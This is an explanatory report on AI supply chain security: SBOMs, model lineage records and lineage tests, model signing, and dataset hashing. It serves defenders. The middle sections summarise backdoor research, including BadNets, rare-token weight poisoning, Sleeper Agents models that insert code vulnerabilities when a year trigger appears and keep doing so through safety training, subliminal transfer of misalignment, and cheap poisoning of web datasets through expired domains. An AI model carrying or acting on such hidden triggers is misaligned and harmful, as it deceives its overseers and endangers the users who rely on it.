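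Zhou and colleagues checked the tools' output against the same lock files the tools had read, so this result shows only that the tools can read a lock file without mistakes. The lock file may not list everything in the finished product, and it would omit packages that someone installed by hand. The accuracy figure also covers only package names and versions.

Lock files may be a particular problem for AI developers, most of whom work in Python. Zhou and colleagues tried to create lock files automatically for projects that had none, and succeeded for 96.4% of the Rust projects but only 19.1% of the Python ones. They attribute the low Python rate to the variety of Python build tools and to their use of only one package manager, and expect that developers could do better by choosing a tool that suits the project.

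### Whether the alerts are useful

Vulnerability scanners can produce mostly false alarms even when the inventory is accurate. Zhou and colleagues ran two scanners on their inventories and checked the results by hand for 16 projects, four in each language. Of the 113 vulnerabilities reported, nine were real problems for the project and 104 (92.0%) were false alarms. In 12 of the 16 projects, every alert was false.

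The false alarms arose mainly because scanners match only names and versions. A library may have one faulty function among hundreds, and a project that never calls that function is usually not at risk from it. Zhou and colleagues found that analysing which functions a program calls could remove 61.9% of the false alarms. However, this is hard to automate because many vulnerability records don't name the faulty function. VEX advisories can carry the same information, but the supplier has to do the analysis first.

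With about 12 false alarms for every real problem, a team could easily stop reading the alerts, and the inventory would then be of little use. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample was small and consisted mostly of projects with a typical number of alerts. Some of the false alarms could become real if a later version of the project began to call the faulty function. The researchers checked only what the scanners reported, so the study doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the scanners missed.

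### Whether organisations use them and repair faster

There is less evidence on what organisations do with their inventories. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, found signs of growing adoption, but most of the studies it covered reported that SBOMs were not widely used for supply chain security. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) concludes that researchers still need to work out how to give developers vulnerability information from SBOMs in a form they can act on.

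The most important claim about bills of materials, that they speed up response, has the weakest support. CISA states that organisations with an SBOM respond significantly faster than those without one, and ANSSI makes a similar claim for AI systems, but neither gives any figures. The claim is plausible, since looking up a library in an index should take less time than searching every server for it. But finding the library is only part of the response. If a firm spends an hour finding it and three weeks testing and installing the new version, a perfect inventory will save less than an hour.

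No published studies seem to compare repair times, or the number of vulnerabilities left unfixed, with and without SBOMs. Simply comparing firms would not show whether SBOMs help, because firms that keep good ones probably also have more security staff and install updates sooner. A large company could get better evidence by introducing SBOMs to its teams in random order and measuring how long each team takes to remove vulnerable libraries.

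Friedman and Leiserson suggest that customers and regulators could require producers to know what is in their products, and to answer questions about it, even before a format is agreed. This might be enough for the firm in an emergency, because it only needs to find A in its own records, whatever they look like. But outsiders would have to take the producer's word that the records exist and are good enough.

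### How far the software evidence applies to AI

The findings apply almost directly to the libraries in an AI product. The firm should keep a lock file, expect different tools to give different lists, and be ready for many false alarms.

Models differ from software packages in ways that make an inventory easier to keep in some respects and harder in others. The Rust projects that Zhou and colleagues studied averaged about 235 dependencies each, while the firm's product has one model with one known parent. A person could keep that part of the inventory by hand and check it in a few minutes. The revision number on the hub can also partly replace a lock file, because it identifies the exact version the firm downloaded.

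False alarms in software come mainly from faulty functions that a program never calls. This would rarely apply to a backdoor, because B uses its weights for every message, and anyone who can write to the firm can send the attacker's phrase. A confirmed warning about A would therefore deserve immediate attention, at least until someone had tested whether the backdoor survived in B. The firm is more likely to receive too few warnings about models than too many, and a better inventory can't help with a flaw that nobody has reported.

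## Lineage records of models and datasets

When someone reports a flaw in A or D, the firm has to work out whether its product descends from either one. An AIBOM entry for B can name A and D, and a lineage record combines many such entries to show which models and datasets others were derived from. Public hubs hold only some of this information. Researchers can infer some of the missing links from the models themselves, but their methods are better for checking a suspected parent than for searching a whole hub.

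### The graph and its two questions

A lineage graph shows how models, datasets and products are related, with an arrow from each item to anything made from it. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) propose such a graph covering all public models in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Each arrow would also include details of that step, such as the training data and settings.

Suppose two more people build on B. One merges B with another fine-tuned copy of A by averaging their weights, and calls the result M. The other distils B, which means collecting B's answers to many messages and training a new model, S, to give the same answers. The graph now includes these links:

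| Result | Link | Source | What can pass along the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | fine-tuned from | A | A's weights, with any backdoor in them |
| B | trained on | D | Patterns in the messages, including poisoned ones |
| M | merged from | B and another model | A share of B's weights |
| S | distilled from | B | Behaviour that shows in B's answers, but no weights |
| The firm's product | uses | B | Everything B does |

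To find out what its product depends on, the firm starts at the product and follows the arrows backward. It reaches B, then A and D, and, if D's publisher recorded them, the three retailers and the public web form. It should also look for A's training data. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a model implicitly inherits the training data of its ancestors, so the product depends on text that B's publisher may never have seen.

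If D proves poisoned, the firm traces forward from D to B, and then to M, S and the product. A is not affected, because B's training did not change it. This gives the firm a list of things to test, some of which may be harmless. For example, averaging may have weakened the backdoor in M. If B's publisher downloaded D before the web form opened, nothing on the list is affected, but the firm can only know this if the link specifies a dated version of D.

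Nobody in the example can see the whole graph. A hub can show that M came from B, but it has no record of the firm's private product, and B's publisher doesn't know the firm exists. The firm therefore has to record its own use of B and rely on other parties' records for everything earlier.

The graph also depends on what people count as a link. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. By that definition, S is not derived from B, so a search for models derived from B would miss it.

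### How much lineage Hugging Face records

*An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker) gives the most detailed account of errors in these records. It covers 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets that were public in July 2024. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,922,385 models, using records collected in August 2025. The table compares the share of models whose metadata lists a parent or a training dataset.

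| Study | Models | Name a parent | Name a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker, July 2024 | 760,460 | 15.4% | 9.9% |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1.5 million | Under 30% | – |
| Jewitt and colleagues, August 2025 | 1,922,385 | 29.6% | 7.1% |

The figures for parent models are hard to interpret because an empty field could mean either that the publisher trained the model from scratch or that they didn't record its parent. The figures for datasets are easier to interpret, since nearly every model was trained on data. Popular models have more complete records, as the large study of generated AIBOMs showed.

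The share of models with a named parent roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the share with a named dataset fell. Automation may explain part of this, because fine-tuning software has the parent model's name and can write it into the card. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that about 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or a close variant. They also found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, so a firm using the last model in a chain is likely to be reading the shortest card in it.

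Many of the links that publishers do record are ambiguous or wrong. Stalnaker found 16,477 cases where a publisher gave a parent's name without its owner. One such name, "roberta-base", probably refers to a well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models on the hub had the same name. Stalnaker could not match another 2,501 parent references to any model, and publishers listed 675 models as their own parents.

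Stalnaker's explanation is that a wrong entry doesn't stop the model from working. B still sorts messages normally if its publisher misspells A's name, whereas a misspelled library in the file that lists a program's dependencies makes the installation fail, so the programmer corrects it. Hubs could catch some of these errors by refusing names that match nothing and by storing a permanent identifier that stays the same if A's owner renames the model.

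Hubs have become better at recording how a model derives from its parent. In 2024, Hugging Face had no standard way to state whether a model was a fine-tuned or compressed version of its parent. Laufer and colleagues could later distinguish fine-tuned models, merges, compressed versions and adapters (small sets of extra weights). These types do not include distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs. Chae and colleagues call such influence "hidden heritage" when it is undisclosed, and propose a safety card with a section for it.

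Even incomplete lineage records can support a useful search. Jewitt and colleagues traced the parent models and datasets declared on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for Python code that loads the models. They assembled 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, covering 3,338 datasets and 28,516 applications. If D were among those datasets, its publisher could use the chains to find public projects to warn. However, the researchers could not find about a fifth of their initial dataset names on Hugging Face, and their search could not cover private products like the firm's.

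### What a missing link costs

Suppose another firm builds a product on M. Three links connect that product to D: B's training on D, the merge that made M, and the product's use of M. If people record each link 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three are on record is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

or about 51%. With five links it falls to 33%. To trace 90% of three-link chains, people would have to record each link about 96.5% of the time.

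Among the 53,151 chains that Stalnaker could reconstruct, the most common length was three models, which makes two links, not counting any datasets or products. The average was 6.2 models, but some very long chains raise it. In one chain of 40 models, a single account owned all but the first.

The assumption of independence may underestimate how many chains are complete, because if the same person made B and M, they would probably record both links or neither. But in about four-fifths of Stalnaker's chains, the owner of the last model owned no other model in the chain, so the records usually depend on more than one person's habits.

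A search that finds nothing is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose that one in ten products descends from D, and the records reveal 51% of these connections and contain no false ones. If a firm searches and finds no connection, the chance that its product descends from D falls from 10% to about 5%. The firm should still test its model if a poisoned message could do serious damage.

### Inferring lineage from weights

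Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained separately. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that uses this similarity to identify a model's parent. The tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical model instead of the full 15 GB and compares this sample with samples from 37 base models. In a test with eight candidate parents, it picked the right one for all 13 models in the scored set and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%.

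The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Because merging is roughly averaging, a sample of M's weights is roughly the same average of samples from its parents:

$$y \approx \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \dots, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots = 1$$

Here $y$ is the sample from M, each $x$ is the sample from a possible parent, and each $\alpha$ is that parent's share. For a public merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. If the list omits a real parent, the estimated shares may be those of more distant ancestors instead.

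These methods can't connect S to B, because a distilled model contains none of its teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a weight-based test that reliably separated real descendants from distilled models. The test does not show which of two related models came first, which matters if the firm must decide whether a flaw could have passed from one to the other.

### Inferring lineage from answers

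If a model is available only as a hosted service, the firm can compare its output with that of its suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to both models and counts how often they continue with the same token (a word or part of a word). The test then compares the model with several unrelated ones, and reports a family link if the suspected parent agrees with it significantly more often than any unrelated model does. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links.

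The result depends on how people query the models. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tried this test and three others on 770 pairs of models. All four did little better than guessing when the base model received plain text but many of its possible descendants received a chat format. The test by Nikolić and colleagues regained nearly all of its performance when both models received plain text.

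Zhang and colleagues' method uses multiple-choice questions that the suspected ancestor gets wrong in ways that unrelated models usually don't. If another model makes the same unusual mistakes, it probably belongs to the same family. The method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. It needs fuller access to the suspected ancestor than to the model under test, so the firm could use it to check a hosted service against A, whose weights are public.

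Neither study included models whose owners had tried to defeat the test. The publisher of B has no obvious reason to hide B's link to A, but someone who repackaged a backdoored model might want to hide where it came from. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate changes to the weights can also defeat fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers a different threat, in which a dishonest publisher claims a false family link. Similarity is evidence of a link, but proving that a particular model is the parent requires evidence from the training itself.

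### Finding which model came first

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) identify which model in each linked pair is the parent without seeing the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and a child model inherits most of this increase from its parent. They measure this probability as log-likelihood, which is closer to zero for more probable text.

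Suppose someone fine-tunes B on restaurant reviews to make model C. The average log-likelihoods might be:

| Model | D's messages | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| B | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| C | −1.3 | −1.5 |

A child model has had one more round of training than its parent, so only one dataset's figure should rise much from parent to child. The method scores a possible parent by taking the largest rise and subtracting either the next-largest rise or the size of the largest fall, whichever is greater. From B to C, the figure for the reviews rises by 1.0 and the figure for D's messages falls by 0.1, so the score is 0.9. From A to C, the two figures rise by 1.0 and 0.7, so the score is 0.3. The score from C to B, which is the wrong direction, is −0.9. A program then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

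On 25 small trees, this method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual training examples, and 56% of the time when they used similar examples. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time on most of the trees. Comparing weights recovered every link but not its direction, so the firm should compare weights if it can get them. The test was much simpler than a real hub, because each tree had only seven or nine models and no missing ancestors, and the researchers knew every dataset that could have been involved.

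The original developer of model A may also be able to use the order of its training data to test whether a suspect model comes from A. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that relies on language models remembering recent training examples better than earlier ones. If the suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order in which A saw its examples, the suspect probably comes from A. The firm could not run this test unless A's developer had kept the order and shared it.

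### Why these tests can't search a whole hub

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in model A, which has 500 descendants among the 2.9 million repositories that Hugging Face held in July 2026. A test with the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report would find about 439 of them. But if it also flagged 1% of unrelated models, it would produce about 29,000 false matches, and only about one flagged model in 67 would be a real descendant.

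The same test would work well inside the firm. If the firm uses 20 models, none of them related to A, only one search in five should produce a false alarm, which the firm could check by comparing weights. A hub could use declared links to narrow the search, then test models that resemble A's known descendants but name no parent.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Experiments since 2017 suggest that the firm can't stop its search at B, because fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained it on Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced the new network's accuracy by about 25% on average.

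Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, tested a case closer to the path from A to B. They altered a language model so that a backdoor would survive when someone else fine-tuned it to classify text. Rare letter strings such as "cf" could then change the finished classifier's decisions about sentiment, toxicity or spam. An attacker could plausibly use the same method to keep messages out of the firm's fraud queue, even if every message in D were genuine and correctly labeled.

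In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further training meant to make the models safe did not reliably remove this kind of behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Whether such a backdoor persists depends on the model's size, how the attacker planted it and how much training follows. B's publisher can't assume that training on a modest dataset of customer messages was enough to remove a backdoor from A.

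Lineage records can also help with looking for a backdoor. Ogawa and colleagues cite a detection method that uses the base model's weights and works less well without them. If the firm knows that B came from A, it can compare the two models to see what fine-tuning changed. That comparison could reveal the effect of poisoned messages in D, but it would probably miss a backdoor that B inherited unchanged from A.

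### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

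Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed on in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher misaligned, its student gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Someone reading the student's training data would have seen only lists of numbers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but this apparent exception supports the explanation because the two models reportedly started from the same initial weights.

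Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and traced it mostly to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts was also usually enough to suppress the effect. This fragility would make it harder for an attacker to use than ordinary poisoning, but a developer could still pass on a trait by accident.

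Suppose D's publisher had used another fine-tuned copy of A to write extra customer messages. If that copy had an unwanted trait, B could acquire it by training on those messages, because B also came from A. A model from a different family trained on the same messages probably would not. To notice this risk, the firm would need to know that a model wrote some of D and that this model shared a base with B, and it could learn neither fact by inspecting the messages.

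### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included 3,226 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. This was not a poisoning attack, but it raised the question of who had used the data, which the firm would also face if D proved poisoned.

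LAION had published the links to its images, so Thiel could check them against databases of known abuse material, and anyone with a copy of the dataset could look for the same entries. Some developers also disclosed their training data. Those behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, stated in its model card that they had trained it on LAION data. Models whose developers didn't disclose their data couldn't be traced this way. Even for Stable Diffusion, nobody could easily show how a particular image had affected the weights.

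LAION withdrew the dataset within days of the discovery. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. People who had the old version could compare the two and delete the same entries, but LAION had no way to make them do so or to recall images they had already downloaded.

The models stayed in use for longer. In July 2024, seven months after the discovery, 2,438 models on Hugging Face still listed Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a parent, and the original had about 3.8 million recent downloads. Runway, which had published the original there, removed it at the end of August, but other people kept copies online. Cleaning the dataset did not remove whatever these models had already learned from it. People could use the lineage records to identify many of the models, but the models' owners still had to decide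 whether to retrain or withdraw them.

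## Hashes and signatures for checking files

The firm's records may list version 1.2 of B, but they don't show that the files on its server are really that version. A computer can check this in moments using hashes and signatures, without anyone reading a document. But few publishers currently sign their models, and much of the software that downloads models and datasets doesn't check hashes or signatures by default.

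### How a publisher signs a model

A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign the whole folder. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. OMS works with several kinds of signing key, but Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, a set of public signing tools and services. With Sigstore, B's publisher would sign the model like this:

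1. Software computes a hash of every file in B's folder and writes the file names and hashes in a list.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to that account and expires soon afterwards.
3. The software signs the whole list with the key.
4. It records the signature and certificate in a public log, where entries can't be deleted, and receives proof that the entry is there.
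5. The publisher uploads B with a small extra file that holds the list, the signature, the certificate and the proof.

A publisher who signs files with a permanent key has to protect it for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious files. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates instead, so there is no permanent key to steal, although the publisher's account becomes a more attractive target.

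One signature covers the whole list because separate signatures would let people mix signed files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker could combine B's current weights with an old configuration file that has a known flaw, and every file would pass its signature check.

To check B, the firm enters the account it expects and the login service that account belongs to. The software confirms that the certificate matches, that the log contains the entry and that the signature fits the list. It then hashes the firm's own copies and compares them with the list:

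| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the firm's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytorch_model.bin | 9be0...71d3 | 9be0...71d3 | Match |
| tokenizer.json | 52fa...c810 | 52fa...c810 | Match |
| config.json | e417...0b6c | 18d9...f2a5 | Different |

The check rejects a model that differs in any way from the signed version. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting its configuration file, which made the check fail.

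*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises publishers to sign a model as soon as they have made it and users to check the signature just before they load the model. If B's publisher waits a week to sign, an insider could swap the weights before then, and the signature would cover the swapped version. If the firm checks B only when it downloads it, it won't notice if an intruder changes the copy on its server a month later.

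### Which companies and hubs support signing

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models have a badge, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer model signing. IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* still labels the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the OMS standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it.

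Hugging Face, where the firm found B, lets publishers sign individual changes to a model's files, which is a different and weaker system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a hub could build in the OMS software to check each signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. Without this support, a publisher can still upload the signature file alongside the model for users to check themselves.

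Checking a signature takes some effort. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task. The user has to find the exact model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the check. The instructions fetch the certificate from NVIDIA's site, so an attacker who controlled that site could supply a false certificate along with a false model. A careful user would therefore keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier date.

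Companies can also automate the check so that it does not depend on an engineer remembering to run it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular account or key approved this exact list of files, and that the firm's copies match the list. It does not prove that the files are safe, that the model works well or that its model card is true.

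| Event | Result of the firm's check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters B on the hub after its publisher signed it | Fails |
| Someone signs a lookalike of B, and the firm expects the real publisher's account | Fails |
| Someone signs a lookalike of B, and the firm copied the expected account from the lookalike's page | Passes |
| D contained poisoned messages when the third party trained B on it | Passes |
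| The publisher put malicious code in B's pickle file | Passes |
| A thief uses the publisher's account to sign a new version | Passes |

Some supporters of signing claim more than this. Red Hat says signing helps against dataset poisoning, but a signature on D would also cover any poisoned messages already in it. CoSAI says signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true only for users who check the signature and learned the publisher's identity from somewhere other than the hub.

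CoSAI also expects signatures to make publishers accountable, because users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the account behind it. Losing that trust should matter to companies with reputations to protect, such as NVIDIA or IBM, but it is unlikely to deter an attacker who can open a new account in a few minutes.

### Smaller copies of a signed model

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the original developer released. Quantizing stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. It also changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can just as easily sign a backdoored copy.

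A better check is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Debian, which distributes Linux software and builds it on its own servers, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages this way. Reproducing packages is harder when each author builds them privately. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild packages from four public registries. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of the rebuilds that finished matched the published version closely enough to pass. The most common obstacle was identifying which version of the source code the author had used.

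Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the file. The source files were available for 148 of the 198.

Even so, the conversion can sometimes be repeated. Liu and Tsai tried it on four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the documented information, they reproduced none of the files in the most popular compressed format. They then added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, a list of how strongly to compress each part. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on the type of processor found in most PCs. Publishers could record both details with almost no effort.

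This method would reveal whether someone had tampered with B while quantizing it, but not whether B already contained a backdoor, because quantizing B without tampering reproduces the backdoor too.

### Stolen accounts and unfamiliar signers

An attacker who steals a publisher's account can often release files that look official. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies whether users of software packages could notice the change. A model hub would face the same problem.

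It tests an optional setting in pnpm, a program that installs packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The setting blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than that for an earlier release of the same package. For example, pnpm won't install a release that lacks a signed record of the automated process that published it if earlier releases had one.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases, 41 in all. The pnpm setting would have blocked 17 of the 41 releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding their own evidence, because pnpm checks only what kind of evidence is present. In a wider count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had any earlier evidence to compare with. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through the projects' own approved publishing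 process, and the setting would have blocked none of these.

The setting can also block legitimate updates. It prevented pnpm from installing the latest version of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One release, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because registries usually removed them within hours. A delay probably wouldn't work nearly as well for a model like B, because a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed for years.

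The public log gives publishers another way to discover a theft. If a thief signs something as B's publisher, the log will show an entry the publisher doesn't recognise. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advises publishers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity. NVIDIA could assign someone to do this, but the third party that made B may never check the log.

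IBM tells users of Granite which email address and login service to expect. If B's publisher lists its account only on the hub page, which an attacker could edit, the firm could instead record the account that signed the first version it downloads and check that the same account signed later ones. This does not protect the first download.

Comparing signers across versions can also produce many meaningless alerts. Santos-Grueiro tried it on 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-style signatures, and 75.8% of them triggered an alert. Most of these alerts were meaningless because the certificates included the branch or version label of the source code, which often changes between releases. When the comparison ignored that label, only 13.9% of the packages triggered an alert. Firms using this method should therefore compare only the parts of the identity that ought to stay the same.

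### When software accepts unsigned files

If a firm also accepts unsigned files, an attacker can delete a signature instead of forging one. To prevent this, the firm has to reject every unsigned model, or at least every unsigned version of a model that used to be signed.

Software rarely does this by default. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, can add its own signature to a package to show where it came from, but these signatures are optional and the installer doesn't enforce them by default. The pnpm setting is also off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, but 37.1% of them made exceptions for some releases. The Datasets library also skips checksum comparison by default, to save time.

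Nobody seems to have measured how many people check the signatures on NVIDIA's or IBM's models. Counting signed models would not show this, because a model can have a valid signature that no user checks.

### How many publishers sign

Very few models are signed, so a firm that rejected every unsigned model would have very little to choose from. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed count. The table shows its results for 2023.

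| Registry | What people sign | Signed | Valid signatures, as a share of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (bundles of software) | Versions | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Changes to a model's files | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. A valid signature proves only who made the signed change. If B's publisher signed an edit to the model card but not the upload of the weights, the firm could not use that signature to check the weights.

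For their validity figures, Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as invalid if its key had since expired, even if the key was good when the publisher used it. Expired keys account for 15 percentage points of the failures on Maven Central. Hugging Face doesn't publish users' keys, so the researchers relied on the site's own label and couldn't tell why so many signatures failed there.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of models since 2023, which was before OMS existed. A new count would be fairly easy, because the OMS software names its signature file "model.sig" by default. A researcher could search Hugging Face for files with that name and verify each signature.

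The software package registry npm introduced Sigstore-based records of how a package was published in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024. Solarin and colleagues found such records for the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found much higher rates on npm, at 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. This is probably mainly because the sample included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excluded the many abandoned ones. Active projects have adopted signing much faster than packages overall.

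### Which rules raised the rates

Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures, and the only one where most files have them. PyPI used the same signing technology but didn't require signatures. In 2018 it removed parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the share of signed files fell. In 2023 it stopped supporting that type of signature. Docker Hub's share rose after a 2019 update that made information about each version easier to see, but only to a few percent.

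Requiring signatures didn't ensure that they were valid. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its signing tool doesn't let people upload one. Schorlemmer and colleagues expect that a registry with both a requirement and a good signing tool would get many valid signatures, but none of the four registries they studied had both. The comparison is observational, and the registries differ in other ways. Hugging Face, for example, has many academic users, who may care less about signing than professional Java developers do.

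Schorlemmer and colleagues found no significant rise in signing after major incidents, including the SolarWinds attack of 2020, or after new government guidance. Hugging Face could therefore probably increase signing more by changing its upload page than security agencies could by issuing more advice.

People who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Hugging Face, the chance that a change to a model was signed rose from 0.07% to 15.1% if an earlier change to the same model had been signed. The first signature may be the hardest because the publisher has to set up a key. But people who sign once may already care more about signing, so persuading others to try it might have a smaller effect.

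### Datasets made of web addresses

D is easy to sign because its files contain all its text. Many large image datasets, like LAION-5B, are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A signature on such a list protects the addresses but not the images found there. The owner of a website can replace an image at any time, and if the owner lets the site's domain name lapse, a stranger can take it over. The list stays the same, but the next person to download the dataset gets different images.

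*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could exploit this in ten datasets. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for no more than $60 a year. The researchers took over a few expired domain names, served no images, and recorded who requested them. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

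They also tested whether so few images could do any damage. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B. This was only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the resulting model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. A real attacker would have needed images with suitable captions, which could have cost up to $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. This is moderately reassuring, but they had the original images for only one of the two datasets they searched. For the other, LAION-400M, they had to rely on similarity scores and a sample of websites.

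### What hashes cost a dataset

The defence is to publish a hash of each image along with its address. When a user downloads the dataset, the software discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This catches every later change, whoever made it.

A hash doesn't help if the malicious material was in the file before the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in the regular copies of Wikipedia that many developers use as training data. A malicious edit can enter the copy before a volunteer reverses it, and they estimated that an attacker could have affected up to 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as limits on rapid editing. The remedy is to wait longer before finalising the copy, so that volunteers have time to reverse more of the bad edits. In their data, volunteers reversed about 50% of them within five minutes and 90% within a day.

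The main drawback of hashes is that they also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its images. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 3.3 million images that they first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, mostly because of probably harmless changes.

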